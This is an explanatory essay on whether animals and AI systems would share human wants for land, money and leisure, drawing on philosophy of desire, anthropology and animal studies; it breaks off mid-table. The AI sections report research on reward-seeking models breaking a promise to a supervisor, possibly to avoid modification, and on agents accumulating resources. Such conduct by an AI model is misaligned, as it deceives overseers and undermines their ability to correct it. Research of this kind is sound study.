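# Whether non-human minds would share human motives such as wanting land, money or leisure

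## What it means to want something, and what is being asked

People commonly want land, money and leisure, and they commonly try to escape boredom. The question is whether animals, artificial systems and any intelligent life that evolved elsewhere would share these motives. It draws on anthropology, the study of animal behavior, machine learning and the philosophy of mind. The answer may differ by motive, since a creature could defend a territory and have no use for money.

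Suppose an AI system does the job of an office clerk, and its employer offers it a plot of land, a monthly salary and one day off a week. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run, and which could hold property and make contracts in its own name. Through such a company the clerk could have the use of a plot and a bank account, but it might still have no reason to care about either.

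Land gives a human somewhere to live and grow food, and something to leave to children. The clerk doesn't eat and has no children, so the plot would matter only if the clerk wanted to own land for its own sake or had a use for it, such as selling it or putting a data center there. A salary would matter if money could buy something the clerk wanted and somebody let the clerk spend it. A day off would give the clerk leisure, meaning time not spent on work done for a return, which can be rest or freely chosen activity. Rest is worth something to a worker that tires, and freely chosen activity to one that would prefer another occupation or finds its own tedious. A program that neither tires nor prefers anything else would lose nothing by working on its day off.

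### Ends and means

Philosophers distinguish between wanting something for its own sake, called a final want, and wanting it only because it helps to get something else, called an instrumental want. A person who wants a salary to pay the rent has an instrumental want, and if the rent and every other use for cash disappeared, the want should disappear too. A miser who would want more money even on a desert island has a final want for it. One person can want the same thing in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would sleep badly otherwise.

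Instrumental wants are fairly easy to explain. If someone wants a result and comes to believe that money would make it more likely, reasoning alone can make them want money. In a rational agent, this new want is stronger when the result matters more or the money would help more. This process doesn't require human ancestors. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect AI agents to guard money, energy and computing power whatever their goals, an application of the thesis of instrumental convergence. The origin of final wants is much more disputed. A mind that loved land for its own sake would presumably have got that from its ancestry, its training or the example of others.

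Wanting something for itself is easily confused with wanting it as a means to something else, and this confusion can create new wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the reward functions people use to train AI systems often mix the two. A system trained on such a reward function may come to treat the means as an end. It could, for example, come to want money for its own sake without having any human greed.

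### Three theories of desire

Whether the clerk can want anything depends on what wanting is. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) groups the main answers by which effect of desire they treat as essential: action, pleasure or reward-based learning. He defends the learning-based answer in his book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004).

The action theory of desire is the most widely held. On this theory, to want something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe expressed the underlying idea when she wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". The simple version of the theory is too broad, because a woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter but does not want to. Many defenders therefore add belief, and say that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. But Dennis Stampe imagined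 a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way, though he does not want to double-fault. Other critics object that a judgment about duty can move people to act without any desire, or that people want things no action could secure, such as never to have been born.

The pleasure theory holds that wanting requires feeling, because to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson supports this by imagining a creature that can feel but has never been able to act. It would still seem to want whatever pleased it. The usual objection is that the theory confuses an effect with its cause, since people seem to feel pleased because they got what they wanted. Schroeder adds that in mild depression pleasure fades more than desire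 does. A review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews rates his case against the pleasure theory as less persuasive than his case against the action theory.

On Schroeder's reward theory, to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the process by which a good outcome strengthens whatever led to it. In humans and many other animals, the brain's dopamine system carries out this learning. Schroeder thinks this system is the common cause of the familiar signs of desire, such as action and pleasure. These are normal effects of a desire, but a desire could in principle lack them. Some evidence supports separating pleasure from the reward system, since rats without a working dopamine system can still enjoy tastes. But the theory also implies that an organism could want sunny days with no urge to seek them and no gladness when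 they came, which many people find hard to accept.

Schroeder also treats the desire for food as instrumental, a means to satisfying an unconscious final want for homeostasis, the keeping of internal conditions such as blood sugar within the limits a body needs. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic finds it implausible that a hungry child reaching for a roll has balanced blood chemistry as her only final want, and wants to eat the roll merely as a means to it. This objection seems right, because what a want does for the body is not the same as what the child wants. The same caution applies to any biological account of why people want land or rest.

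### A rat, a thermostat and a language model

Rats want things according to all three theories. They act to get away from cats and to be near other rats, they have the dopamine system, and they appear to enjoy some tastes. An animal without language can also want something quite specific. An owl that wants a vole wants to eat one soon, and would probably not be satisfied by possessing one someday.

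A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches on the boiler whenever the room is colder. The simplest action theory counts this as wanting a warm room, for the same bad reason that it counted the stutter as a want. Adding belief to the theory only moves the difficulty, because we must then decide whether the thermostat believes that the room is cold. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare a falling apple with a person buying coffee. Explaining the apple's fall by a desire to fall is no simpler than explaining it by gravity, and probably predicts less. Explaining the purchase through cell biology would be enormously complicated for little gain in accuracy, so the person counts as wanting coffee.

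Like the apple, the thermostat doesn't count as wanting anything under interpretationism, because its short wiring diagram explains its behavior and also predicts what will happen when the sensor breaks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, attribute a similar condition to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom talk of beliefs and desires must explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. There is also no reason to think a thermostat feels pleasure, and an ordinary one learns nothing, so it fails the reward theory too. However, Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have desires and does not require consciousness.

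Developers build a language model in two phases. In pre-training, a neural network processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts itself to predict what comes next. Given the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* without its last word, it learns to assign that word a higher probability. Good prediction requires some model of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he is after the same job. No one could continue the story sensibly without representing what each of them wants. In post-training, people or other AI systems rate the model's replies, and developers adjust the network toward the better ones until it reliably writes as a helpful assistant, a character called the model's persona. According to *Open Character Training* (2025), leading companies also train for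 traits such as curiosity, so an assistant may sound curious because someone intended it to.

The wants could therefore belong to the network or to the character. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to discuss the character's goals and preferences, as readers do with people in novels. They leave open whether the network has any agency of its own.

On the action theory, whether a system wants something depends a lot on how stable its behavior is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) finds strong evidence that language models represent the world. Researchers could read the state of each square on an Othello board from the internal activity of a model trained only on lists of moves, with an error rate of 1.7%. The paper reaches no verdict on whether language models have firm dispositions to act, though it finds their play in games suggestive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini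 are more confident about language agents, which combine a model with a memory, written goals and a planning routine. In their main example, from 2023, an agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked the answers into its plan. Researchers had typed the goal into the agent's description, but on the action theory it doesn't matter where a want comes from.

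The pleasure theory gives a more doubtful result. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents probably have no pleasure if it is a distinctive felt quality, but some might have it if it is a favorable attitude toward one's own state. The reward theory is even harder to apply. Training does use a reward score, but the score usually comes from outside the model, and the network's settings stay fixed in ordinary use. Schroeder framed his definition with brains in mind, and it is unclear whether a model trained this way uses its own representations to drive learning.

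### Training signal, goal and felt want

The word "reward" makes it easy to confuse a training signal, the score that shapes a system, with a goal, which is whatever the trained system steers toward. A felt want, if there is one, is an experience of wanting. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward builds habits of computation into a network, but that this does not by itself make the network value reward.

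Later evidence complicates this by showing that a system can come to act on what it believes its training rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained some copies on invented documents describing an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task, and others on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing its task. Copies of a version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the completion documents and 9% of the time after training on the honesty documents. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. As in the miser's case, the model may seek the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something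 else, such as avoiding modification, and this method cannot show which.

Acting as though one wants something is different from feeling a desire for it. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played as though it wanted to win when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that Deep Blue certainly had no passion for chess, because its programmers understood its code in detail. The page also rejects the prediction that AI systems will resent working without pay, arguing that humanlike emotions cannot be assumed without further argument. A salary could still be an incentive for an AI without feelings. The legal proposal by Arbel and colleagues relies on agents having goals that money can advance, not on their being conscious.

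### Four questions about one offer

The offer to the clerk raises four questions, which need different evidence:

- Can this mind want anything at all?
- Would it share human final wants? The clerk would have to like owning land, or resting, with nothing further in view.
- Would it share human instrumental wants? The clerk might seek money without any liking for it, given some project that money could advance.
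- Could it pick up human wants by imitation, from people who already have them?

Imitation matters especially for language models because they learn from text, much of it written by people who want land, money and time off. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a common hypothesis that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, and that its values therefore come from whatever those fragments contain.

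*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows on a small scale how a language model can pick up preferences from fictional people. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on sets of 4,000 short stories about people helping other people. In one set, the helper's body language, such as their fingers on a keyboard, hinted that they liked spreadsheet work and disliked giving emotional support. In another set, it hinted at the reverse. The helper never stated a preference and always gave good advice. The model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 36% of the time before training, 43% after neutral stories, 66% after stories of people who liked spreadsheets, and 16% after stories of people who disliked them. The liking also spread to logic puzzles, which were not in the stories, but the dislike barely did. A model could plausibly pick up a taste for days off in the same way.

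### What a choice can show

The spreadsheet figures record a stated preference, meaning what an agent says it would choose. The model named a task but did not have to do it. A revealed preference is what an agent chooses when it must carry out the choice or live with the result. The clerk states a preference by saying it would like Sundays free, and reveals one by giving up a day's pay to take Sunday off. The difference matters a lot for a language model because human writing is full of people saying they would like a day off, and a model trained to predict that writing can produce the sentence whether or not it would act that way.

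Choices of either kind can also show how strong a preference is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences between pairs of options, including gambles, are consistent and numerous enough, they determine how much the agent prefers one thing to another. The result depends only on the structure of the choices, so it would hold equally for an agent with no inner life.

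That is why neither kind of preference settles whether anything is felt. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes wanting something in a behavioral sense, which is only a disposition to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. Warren Quinn's example is a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. His revealed preference is clear, but nothing about a playing radio need appeal to him. Conversely, on the pleasure theory, Strawson's creature, which can be pleased or displeased but cannot act, would have wants that no choice experiment could detect.

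## Why humans want land, money and leisure: evidence from evolution, anthropology and the laboratory

Humans are the only kind of mind known to want land, money and leisure, so the causes of these wants in humans help predict whether other minds would share them. There is little reason to expect a want elsewhere if it depends on something peculiar to human ancestry, but one that follows from scarcity or limited time could arise in very different minds.

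### How evolution produces wants

Natural selection preserves genes that led their carriers to leave more descendants. It can more easily produce animals with simple wants than animals that want descendants and seek food or shelter only as a means to having them. A mouse cannot estimate how a meal will affect the number of its grandchildren, and by the time they are born it is too late to learn from the result. Each simple want is tied to a cue that usually went with successful reproduction in the past, such as sweetness, warmth or the look of a mate. Biologists call inherited traits of this kind adaptations, and animals act on them without calculating the effect on their offspring.

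The clearest evidence comes from animals that respond to a cue even when the benefit it normally signals is missing. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, give several examples from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's work. Male grayling butterflies pursued cardboard disks as if they were females, herring gull chicks begged from a striped knitting needle, and greylag geese brooded an Easter egg. Humans similarly enjoy saccharin, which has almost no food value, and use contraception to have sex without having children. So a creature can want something for its own sake, even though the want spread through the population because it aided reproduction.

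People may also get less satisfaction than they expect from the things they want. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) argues that evolution led people to believe wealth would make them happy, but didn't make them happy once they had it, because contentment is rarely the best strategy for leaving descendants. His example is a lottery winner who is very happy at first but back to normal six months later. If he is right, how strongly people want something is poor evidence that getting it will satisfy them. However, this is an argument from plausibility, and it can apply only to wealth in a broad sense, because money is too recent for natural selection to have shaped beliefs about it.

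### Land

The main evolutionary theory of why humans hold land comes from the study of animals. In 1964 the biologist Jerram Brown proposed that an animal will hold a territory only where the resources in it are "economically defendable", meaning that the animal gains more by keeping others out than it loses in doing so. Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality among Human Foragers*, sets out this reasoning and defines a territory as an area where the resident controls or restricts the use of some resource.

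An animal should defend an area when the benefit of controlling it outweighs the time, energy and risk of defending it. A larger area takes more of all three because there is more ground to patrol, while the benefit levels off once the area holds more food than the owner can use. The best size is the one where the benefit outweighs the burden of defence by the most. When food is very sparse, an animal would need more land than it could patrol, and when food is very abundant, there is nothing to compete over. Territories should therefore appear between these extremes. They should also appear where food is predictable, since guarding a place is pointless if it may be empty when the owner is hungry.

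In 1978, Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith applied this rule to three human groups: the Basin-Plateau Indians of the western United States, the northern Ojibwa of Canada and the Karimojong, who herd cattle and grow crops in Uganda. According to Cashdan's summary, these groups were territorial only when their resources were dense and predictable. In the Great Basin, the Owens Valley Paiute defended their well-watered land. The Western Shoshone relied on pine nuts, which were plentiful in different places from year to year, and did not defend land. Among the Karimojong, individuals had rights to particular sorghum gardens, but herders shared the pasture.

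Territoriality is usually linked with dense resources, but when Cashdan compared four Bushman (or San) groups in the Kalahari, she found that the most territorial lived where resources were sparsest and least predictable. Her explanation is that humans can control land with less effort by controlling entry to the group than by patrolling boundaries. The Vedda of Sri Lanka, whose territories were only two or three hours' walk across, guarded their boundaries directly. They carved pictures of a man with a drawn bow into tree trunks along them and sometimes shot intruders. One traveler had to wait at each boundary for permission to enter and then cross under escort. In Australia, where a single clan's land could cover from 400 to about 1,600 square miles, people controlled entry to the group instead. A visitor who went through a greeting ceremony could use the land's everyday resources as freely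 as the hosts, but the hosts took skipping the ceremony as a sign of hostility. The effort this takes depends little on the size of the territory, so people can be territorial even where resources are sparse.

The anthropologist Kim Hill (1983), in *On Territoriality in Hunter-Gatherers*, called both Cashdan's argument and her data severely flawed. He objected that other animals also limit who may join their groups, and that belonging to a group is not the same as having access to the resources it claims. The second objection seems important, because Cashdan's explanation works only if group membership determines access to those resources.

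Larger comparisons give the defendability rule some support. *An Empirical Comparison of Territorial Ownership Models in Hunter-Gatherer Societies* (2014) used a large database of ethnographic records to test the rule alongside a rival model, in which foragers and their food supply shape each other over time. Both models correctly predicted that foragers are more likely to claim territory where population is denser, fish make up more of the diet and there is more warfare, so the results cannot show that the rule is the right one. Codding, Parker and Jones (2019), in *Territorial behavior among Western North American foragers*, add that ecology is only part of the explanation, because a group has to cooperate internally before it can keep others out.

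People could behave this way without wanting land for its own sake. The Shoshone presumably had the same inherited dispositions as the Paiute, but they did not defend land when doing so would not have been worth the effort. People may have reasoned their way to this pattern, wanting land only as a means to something else, or they may have inherited a tendency to become possessive in the right conditions. Yudkowsky points out that such conditional responses need more complex adaptations than unconditional ones. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather, for example, must also have some way of sensing cold. We cannot determine which explanation is correct from records of who defended what. If reasoning is enough, a mind with no human ancestors could also come to guard territory, provided it needed something scarce and worth guarding.

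### Money

Humans cannot have evolved an adaptation specifically for money. Lea and Webley date money to roughly the last 3,000 years, too short a time for significant genetic change, and note that people from societies without money quickly learn to use it after moving to one that has it. Money was probably invented independently fewer than twenty times, and the other societies that use it got the idea through contact.

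The desire for money is strong. In a 1953 experiment, Schwab asked patients to hang from a gymnasium bar for as long as they could. They lasted about 45 seconds, or about 75 with strong urging and in some cases hypnosis. When he offered them five dollars to beat their records, they averaged 110 seconds.

Lea and Webley contrast two theories of why money, a recent invention, motivates people so strongly. On the tool theory, people want money only for what they can exchange it for. They need no special instinct to want it, just as they need none to find a screwdriver useful. On the drug theory, money also triggers a response that evolved for something else. "Drug" is a metaphor for anything that motivates people by imitating a natural reward without providing the benefit that made the reward worth seeking. Lea and Webley think both theories are needed.

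The tool theory explains why people quickly lose interest in a currency when it collapses. In Latin American and African countries with decades of high inflation, people stopped wanting the local currency but remained eager for dollars. The theory also explains why credit and debit cards caught on fast in many places, although they look and feel nothing like coins.

Lea and Webley's evidence for the drug theory is more varied:

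- Children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects, and British adults remembered their old coins as larger than identical ones with new names.
- People respond partly to the number on a sum of money and not only to what it will buy, an error that economists call money illusion. A worker may be pleased with a 5% raise in a year when prices rose by 5%.
- Young adults in Britain felt that it was wrong to give their mothers cash as a present. People often accept a book token of the same value more readily, even though cash is more useful.
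- In a brain-imaging study, the prospect of an immediate payment activated areas associated with immediate reward. The payment was a token for an online bookshop, so any actual goods were days away.
- Misers hoard money that they never intend to spend.

Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Money illusion may be a mistake in arithmetic, since adjusting every sum for inflation is hard. The researchers whom Lea and Webley cite attribute it partly to the difficulty of thinking in nominal and real value at once. A gift of cash may offend a mother because it resembles payment, but that concerns the meaning of gifts, not how much people want money. The imaging result is more relevant, though a learned signal that goods are coming could also produce it. Misers are the strongest evidence, but they are rare.

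The drug theory also requires a natural reward that money imitates. Lea and Webley suggest two: trading, which they think grew out of exchanging favors with people outside the family, and playing with small objects. They call this part of their argument speculative. They cite a claim that trade is as old as our species, but concede that most anthropologists have thought it developed late.

Critics proposed other explanations. David Booth pointed to hoarding, which is common in animals; laboratory rats will even hoard blocks of wood. Lea and Webley replied that most people save less than they mean to. Ralf-Peter Behrendt traced the desire for money to aggression and the struggle for rank. George Ainslie thought no particular instinct was needed, because people get excited about any prize that is hard enough to win. He knew drivers who admitted being tempted to go farther for cheaper gasoline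 than the savings justified, just for the feeling of winning. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), by Ross and Spurrett, argues that the distinction between tools and drugs is too weak to be useful, since it doesn't clearly classify even sex, food and actual drugs.

Russell Belk rejected the search for a biological basis for wanting money, arguing that children have no inborn attraction to it and learn to want it as they learn manners. Lea and Webley replied that, if so, people should be either much less interested in money or much better mannered. Their reply is not decisive, because money is useful in far more situations than good manners are, and that alone might make the learned desire for it stronger.

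Another explanation, offered by behaviorists, needs no special instinct because money becomes attractive through repeated association with the things it buys. Lea and Webley consider this plausible but unproven, because experimenters have struggled to get animals to associate a single token with several different rewards. The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that begin by serving another motive and then continue without it. This seems to be the simplest explanation of why misers hoard money, and it is close to what Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe in AI systems that come to treat a means as an end. It requires a history of finding money useful, which a non-human mind could also have.

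### Leisure

Economists usually explain working hours with the labor-leisure model, in which a worker has a fixed amount of time and values both income and leisure. If T is the total time, L the leisure time, w the hourly wage and V any income that doesn't come from work, then the worker's income is Y = V + w(T − L). The worker chooses the L that maximizes U(Y, L), where U measures how much the worker values each combination of income and leisure.

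Suppose a clerk divides 12 hours a day between work and leisure, earns $10 an hour, and values each combination at income multiplied by hours of leisure. The clerk does best by working 6 hours, which earns $60 and gives a score of 360. If the employer then cuts the wage to $5 an hour but adds a fixed $30 a day, the clerk would still earn $60 for 6 hours' work, but could now get a higher score by working less.

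| Terms | Hours worked | Free hours | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 an hour | 6 | 6 | $60 | 360 |
| $5 an hour plus $30, same hours | 6 | 6 | $60 | 360 |
| $5 an hour plus $30, best choice | 3 | 9 | $45 | 405 |

The fixed payment matters because the model doesn't firmly predict how a wage change alone would affect hours. If the employer had doubled the clerk's wage to $20 and changed nothing else, the best choice would still have been 6 hours. A higher wage raises the reward for each hour of work, but it also makes the worker richer and better able to afford time off, and these effects can cancel out. Adjusting the fixed payment so that the worker can still just afford the old combination of income and time off removes the ambiguity.

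*A Labor/Leisure Tradeoff in Cognitive Control* (Kool and Botvinick, 2014) used this method to test whether people treat mental effort as labor. In the first experiment, 33 people from the Princeton University community watched a series of faces for 40 minutes and could switch between two tasks at any time. The hard task was to press a button whenever a face matched the one shown three steps earlier, which earned a small wage in M&M's regardless of accuracy. The easy task was to press the button when the face was a child's, with a tone as a reminder, and it earned nothing. "Leisure" here meant an easy task, not rest or a freely chosen activity.

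One to two weeks later, Kool and Botvinick halved the participants' wage and gave each person just enough candy up front to be able to repeat the earlier session exactly. On average, participants spent 29% more time on the easy task and earned 6% less. In a second experiment, with 21 people, Kool and Botvinick doubled the wage and reduced the gift. Time on the easy task fell by 13% and income rose by 9%. Both changes were in the direction the model predicts.

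To test whether participants had simply switched tasks whenever they felt tired, Kool and Botvinick ran a third experiment in which 19 people divided up a 20-minute session in advance. Each person made 32 such choices, with varying wages and gifts, knowing they would have to carry out one of them. The results were similar. Compensated wage cuts raised leisure by 29%, and compensated wage increases lowered it by 15%. Fear of making mistakes did not seem to explain the results either, since people who had done badly during practice did not choose more leisure.

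The samples were small, and participants were paid in candy. In the first experiment, Kool and Botvinick left out 13 people who had spent more than 95% of the session on one task. Eleven of them had chosen the hard task, so a third of the participants wanted almost no leisure on these terms, though some may have expected to rest afterward. The desire for mental ease also varies between people in other studies. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred the easier task overall, but some of them sometimes chose the harder one, especially when it might pay more.

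The labor-leisure model describes the trade-off but doesn't explain why thinking hard feels unpleasant. One older explanation is that mental effort uses up a physical resource, possibly blood glucose. Kool and Botvinick consider the evidence for this mixed at best, and note that the supposed depletion can disappear when people have a better incentive to continue.

Kurzban, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, propose a different explanation. The mental systems needed for demanding work can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them for one task means giving up their next best use, which is the opportunity cost. They argue that people experience the brain's estimate of these costs and benefits as a feeling of effort, which pushes them toward something more worthwhile. *Feeling the force* gives daydreaming as the obvious alternative,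 since it is always available and immediately rewarding. A hard memory task leaves less room for daydreaming than an easy one, so it should feel more effortful. Some philosophers are unconvinced, and *When do we experience effort?* rejects all accounts of effort as a signal of cost, though it grants that such accounts can cover both physical and mental effort.

If the opportunity-cost account is right, the desire for mental rest has little to do with muscles or calories. Any mind that must divide limited capacity among competing tasks would have a reason to drop a task that is no longer worth continuing. But it might not feel strain or use the freed capacity to rest. A mind that could easily add capacity would also have less reason to stop.

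Hunter-gatherers are another source of evidence, because all humans lived by foraging until about 12,000 years ago. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called them "the original affluent society" because, he argued, they met their needs with little work and had plenty of time to rest. Richard Lee's observations of the !Kung in the 1960s suggested that adults spent roughly 12 to 19 hours a week getting food. Critics objected that this figure left out cooking and other necessary chores. When Lee added toolmaking and housework, the total came to a little over 40 hours.

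*Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* supports Sahlins on the basis of energy use. It found that foragers probably needed no more energy per day than people in Western countries do now, while traditional farmers needed more. But energy use is a poor measure of leisure, because people burn calories when they dance as well as when they hunt. According to *Sedentary behavior and cardiovascular disease risk*, human foraging also takes far more work than that of other living apes, which travel only modest distances for food and rest for up to 10 hours a day.

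Even an undisputed figure for leisure time would not show how much leisure people want, because circumstances limit their choices. *Oil palm and gendered time use* compared villages in Indonesian Borneo and found that women in oil palm areas worked about two hours a day more than women in areas of traditional shifting cultivation, and had 72 minutes less for leisure and personal activities. Men had about the same amount of leisure in both places, so it seems unlikely that the women in oil palm areas had less leisure because they wanted less.

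### What is inherited and what is learned

No study described here directly separates inherited from learned influences, as a comparison of twins might, so any division between them is a judgment. The dislike of unrewarded effort is the most likely to be inherited, because it appears even in trivial laboratory tasks, and pigeons and rats make similar trade-offs between work and rest. Weekends and holidays are cultural. The inherited part of wanting land may be only a readiness to guard whatever is worth guarding. Ownership rules differ so much between societies that they must be largely learned. Money is entirely cultural, but many of the wants it serves are inherited, and people may also inherit some liking for trading or collecting.

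Evolutionary explanations are weakest when they are built to fit facts already known. Lea and Webley allow a behavior to count as explained if it helps reproduction now, if it helped in the past, or if it is a by-product of something that did. Almost any behavior meets one of these conditions. Trading, play, hoarding and aggression can each be made to explain the love of money, and Lea and Webley admit that either of their metaphors could be stretched to cover all the evidence. They predict that more abstract forms of money may be less effective tools, because people can't handle them like toys. But they count both the failure of early electronic purses and people's trouble controlling their card spending as consistent with their view, so it is unclear what evidence would count against it.

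The defendability rule is easier to test, because a researcher can measure how dense and predictable the food is before finding out whether anyone defends it. The Kalahari groups did not fit the rule until Cashdan counted greeting ceremonies as a form of defense. That change may well be correct, but the broader rule needs testing on societies that did not inspire it. The labor-leisure trade-off is the best tested of these ideas, because Kool and Botvinick predicted the direction of their results. But their predictions came from economics and required no assumptions about human ancestry.

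## What other animals want: territory, tokens and rest

Many animals defend land. In the laboratory, some also trade tokens for food, or give up part of their food to work less. These animals have no property law, wages or holidays, so a motive they share with people cannot depend entirely on human culture. It could still depend on ancestry, because most of the animals in these experiments are birds and mammals, fairly close relatives of ours.

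### When a sunbird defends its flowers

The golden-winged sunbird weighs 15 grams and feeds on nectar in the Kenyan highlands. In 1975 the biologists Frank Gill and Larry Wolf published an energy budget for it, to find out when a territory is worth having. In Sridhar's interview *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975* (2020), Gill credits the biologist Jerram Brown, who proposed the defendability rule, as an influence.

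Sunbirds suit this kind of accounting because they store very little energy and can starve if they go a day without feeding. *Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of lecture notes from the College of the Holy Cross, works through the 1975 figures. A sunbird needs about 13 kilocalories a day. While awake, it burns about 0.4 kilocalories an hour sitting, 1.0 foraging and 3.0 chasing intruders. It empties a flower in 1.5 seconds, and each microliter of nectar supplies 0.0007 kilocalories. If the average flower holds V microliters, the bird must forage for 7.74/V hours a day.

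Nectar builds up in a territory's flowers because no other bird visits them, so the owner can spend less time foraging and more time sitting. Each hour spent sitting instead of foraging saves 0.6 kilocalories, but an hour of chasing intruders burns 2.6 kilocalories more than an hour of sitting. Dividing the total energy saved in a day by 2.6 gives the maximum number of hours the bird can spend on defense that day without a net loss of energy.

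| Nectar per flower without and with defense | Foraging time saved | Energy saved | Longest defense that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 microliters | 3.87 hours | 2.32 kilocalories | 54 minutes |
| 2 and 3 microliters | 1.29 hours | 0.77 kilocalories | 18 minutes |
| 4 and 6 microliters | 0.65 hours | 0.39 kilocalories | 9 minutes |

The sunbirds typically spent about 17 minutes a day on defense. At that rate, a territory is well worth defending if it raises the nectar in each flower from 1 to 2 microliters, and just worth defending if it raises it from 2 to 3. Defense wastes energy if the nectar rises from 4 to 6, although that is the largest increase, because a bird whose flowers already hold 4 microliters can feed itself in about two hours and has little foraging time left to save.

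Some of these figures are rough because Gill and Wolf took the resting rate from a related species and calculated the energy needed for flight from an equation for other birds. They also noted that the defended flowers may have been better to begin with.

In a later study, *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors*, Gill and Wolf (1979) recorded every visit to marked flowers near Lake Naivasha in 1973 and 1975. In 1973, a dry year, flowers were scarce and some males were strongly territorial. The 1975 season was wetter and richer in flowers, and the birds mostly left them undefended. Territorial males lost about 8% of their nectar to rivals, while males without territories lost at least 36%. To make up for these losses, a male without a territory had to forage for about 25% of the day instead of 15%.

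In 1975 the males were losing a third of the nectar, but they still got 2.7 microliters from each flower without any defense. Gill and Wolf calculated that defending a territory for 3% of the day would have been worthwhile only if each flower yielded at least 5.5 microliters, and the flowers would have yielded only 4.4 even with no rivals. The result depends on how much defense the birds would have needed, since at 2% of the day a yield of 4.0 would have been enough. Some birds became territorial on the occasional days when undefended flowers yielded only 1 to 1.5 microliters.

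The sunbirds were not breeding at the time, and the flowers lasted only a month or two in any one place. Large fields of this plant are a recent by-product of maize farming, so the birds are unlikely to have evolved a specific attachment to them. Their behavior looks more like a general readiness to guard food when the benefits outweigh the effort. The human evidence can plausibly be read the same way.

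### Animals without territories, and territories without hunger

Some nectar feeders live without territories. After his sunbird work, Gill studied long-billed hermits, hummingbirds in Costa Rica that feed on a circuit of undefended flowers. He told Sridhar that he chose them because they were the extreme opposite of territorial.

Some animals hold territories for reasons that have little to do with food. In *Economics of Breeding Territoriality in Male Calliope Hummingbirds*, Armstrong found that defending energy supplies could not explain, even indirectly, why breeding males of this North American species held territories. The territories may instead help the males court females. Male red deer also fight over breeding areas, but first they roar at each other and walk side by side to judge whether a fight is worth the risk.

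Other species defend their territories more as food becomes more plentiful. *Cavity nesting birds show behavioural plasticity to simulated territorial intrusions in response to natural resource pulses* reports weak to moderate evidence that chickadees and nuthatches became more aggressive toward intruders during an outbreak of the beetles they eat. *Terrestrial invasive species alter marine vertebrate behaviour* describes a similar tendency in a reef fish that feeds on algae. Fish beside islands with seabirds, where the algae were more nutritious, were probably more aggressive than fish beside islands overrun by rats, though the data were compatible with no difference.

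These cases don't necessarily conflict with the sunbird results, because a nesting pair can turn extra food into more chicks, whereas a sunbird outside the breeding season has less use for nectar once it has fed itself. How much an animal defends probably depends on both how scarce the food is and what the animal could do with a surplus. Defending a territory also has drawbacks besides the energy it takes. *Good guardian, bad parent*, a study of Darwin's finches, lists several, including injury, a greater risk from predators and time away from other activities.

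### Monkeys with tokens

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that nobody ever saw one dog deliberately exchange bones with another. Researchers have had to introduce money to animals to find out whether they can want it. For *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught tufted capuchin monkeys to buy food with aluminum disks an inch wide. The monkeys had grown up in captivity and had never taken part in a trading study. They had plenty to eat outside the experiment, so they were buying treats.

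Each session began with a tray of 12 tokens. Two experimenters stood on opposite sides of a small chamber, each with a dish of food in one hand and the other hand held out. The monkey bought food from one of them by putting a token in the empty hand. The experimenters swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey that preferred one of them had to switch sides too.

In the first experiment, three monkeys divided their tokens between apple and another food they liked about as much, either gelatin cubes or grapes. At first, each piece cost one token. The experimenters then halved the price of apple by giving two pieces for a token. They also cut the monkeys' budgets to nine or ten tokens, so each monkey could still buy roughly what it had bought before but was not much richer.

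| Monkey | Share of tokens spent on apple, before and after | Pieces of apple bought, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FL | 47% and 69% | 5.6 and 13.8 |
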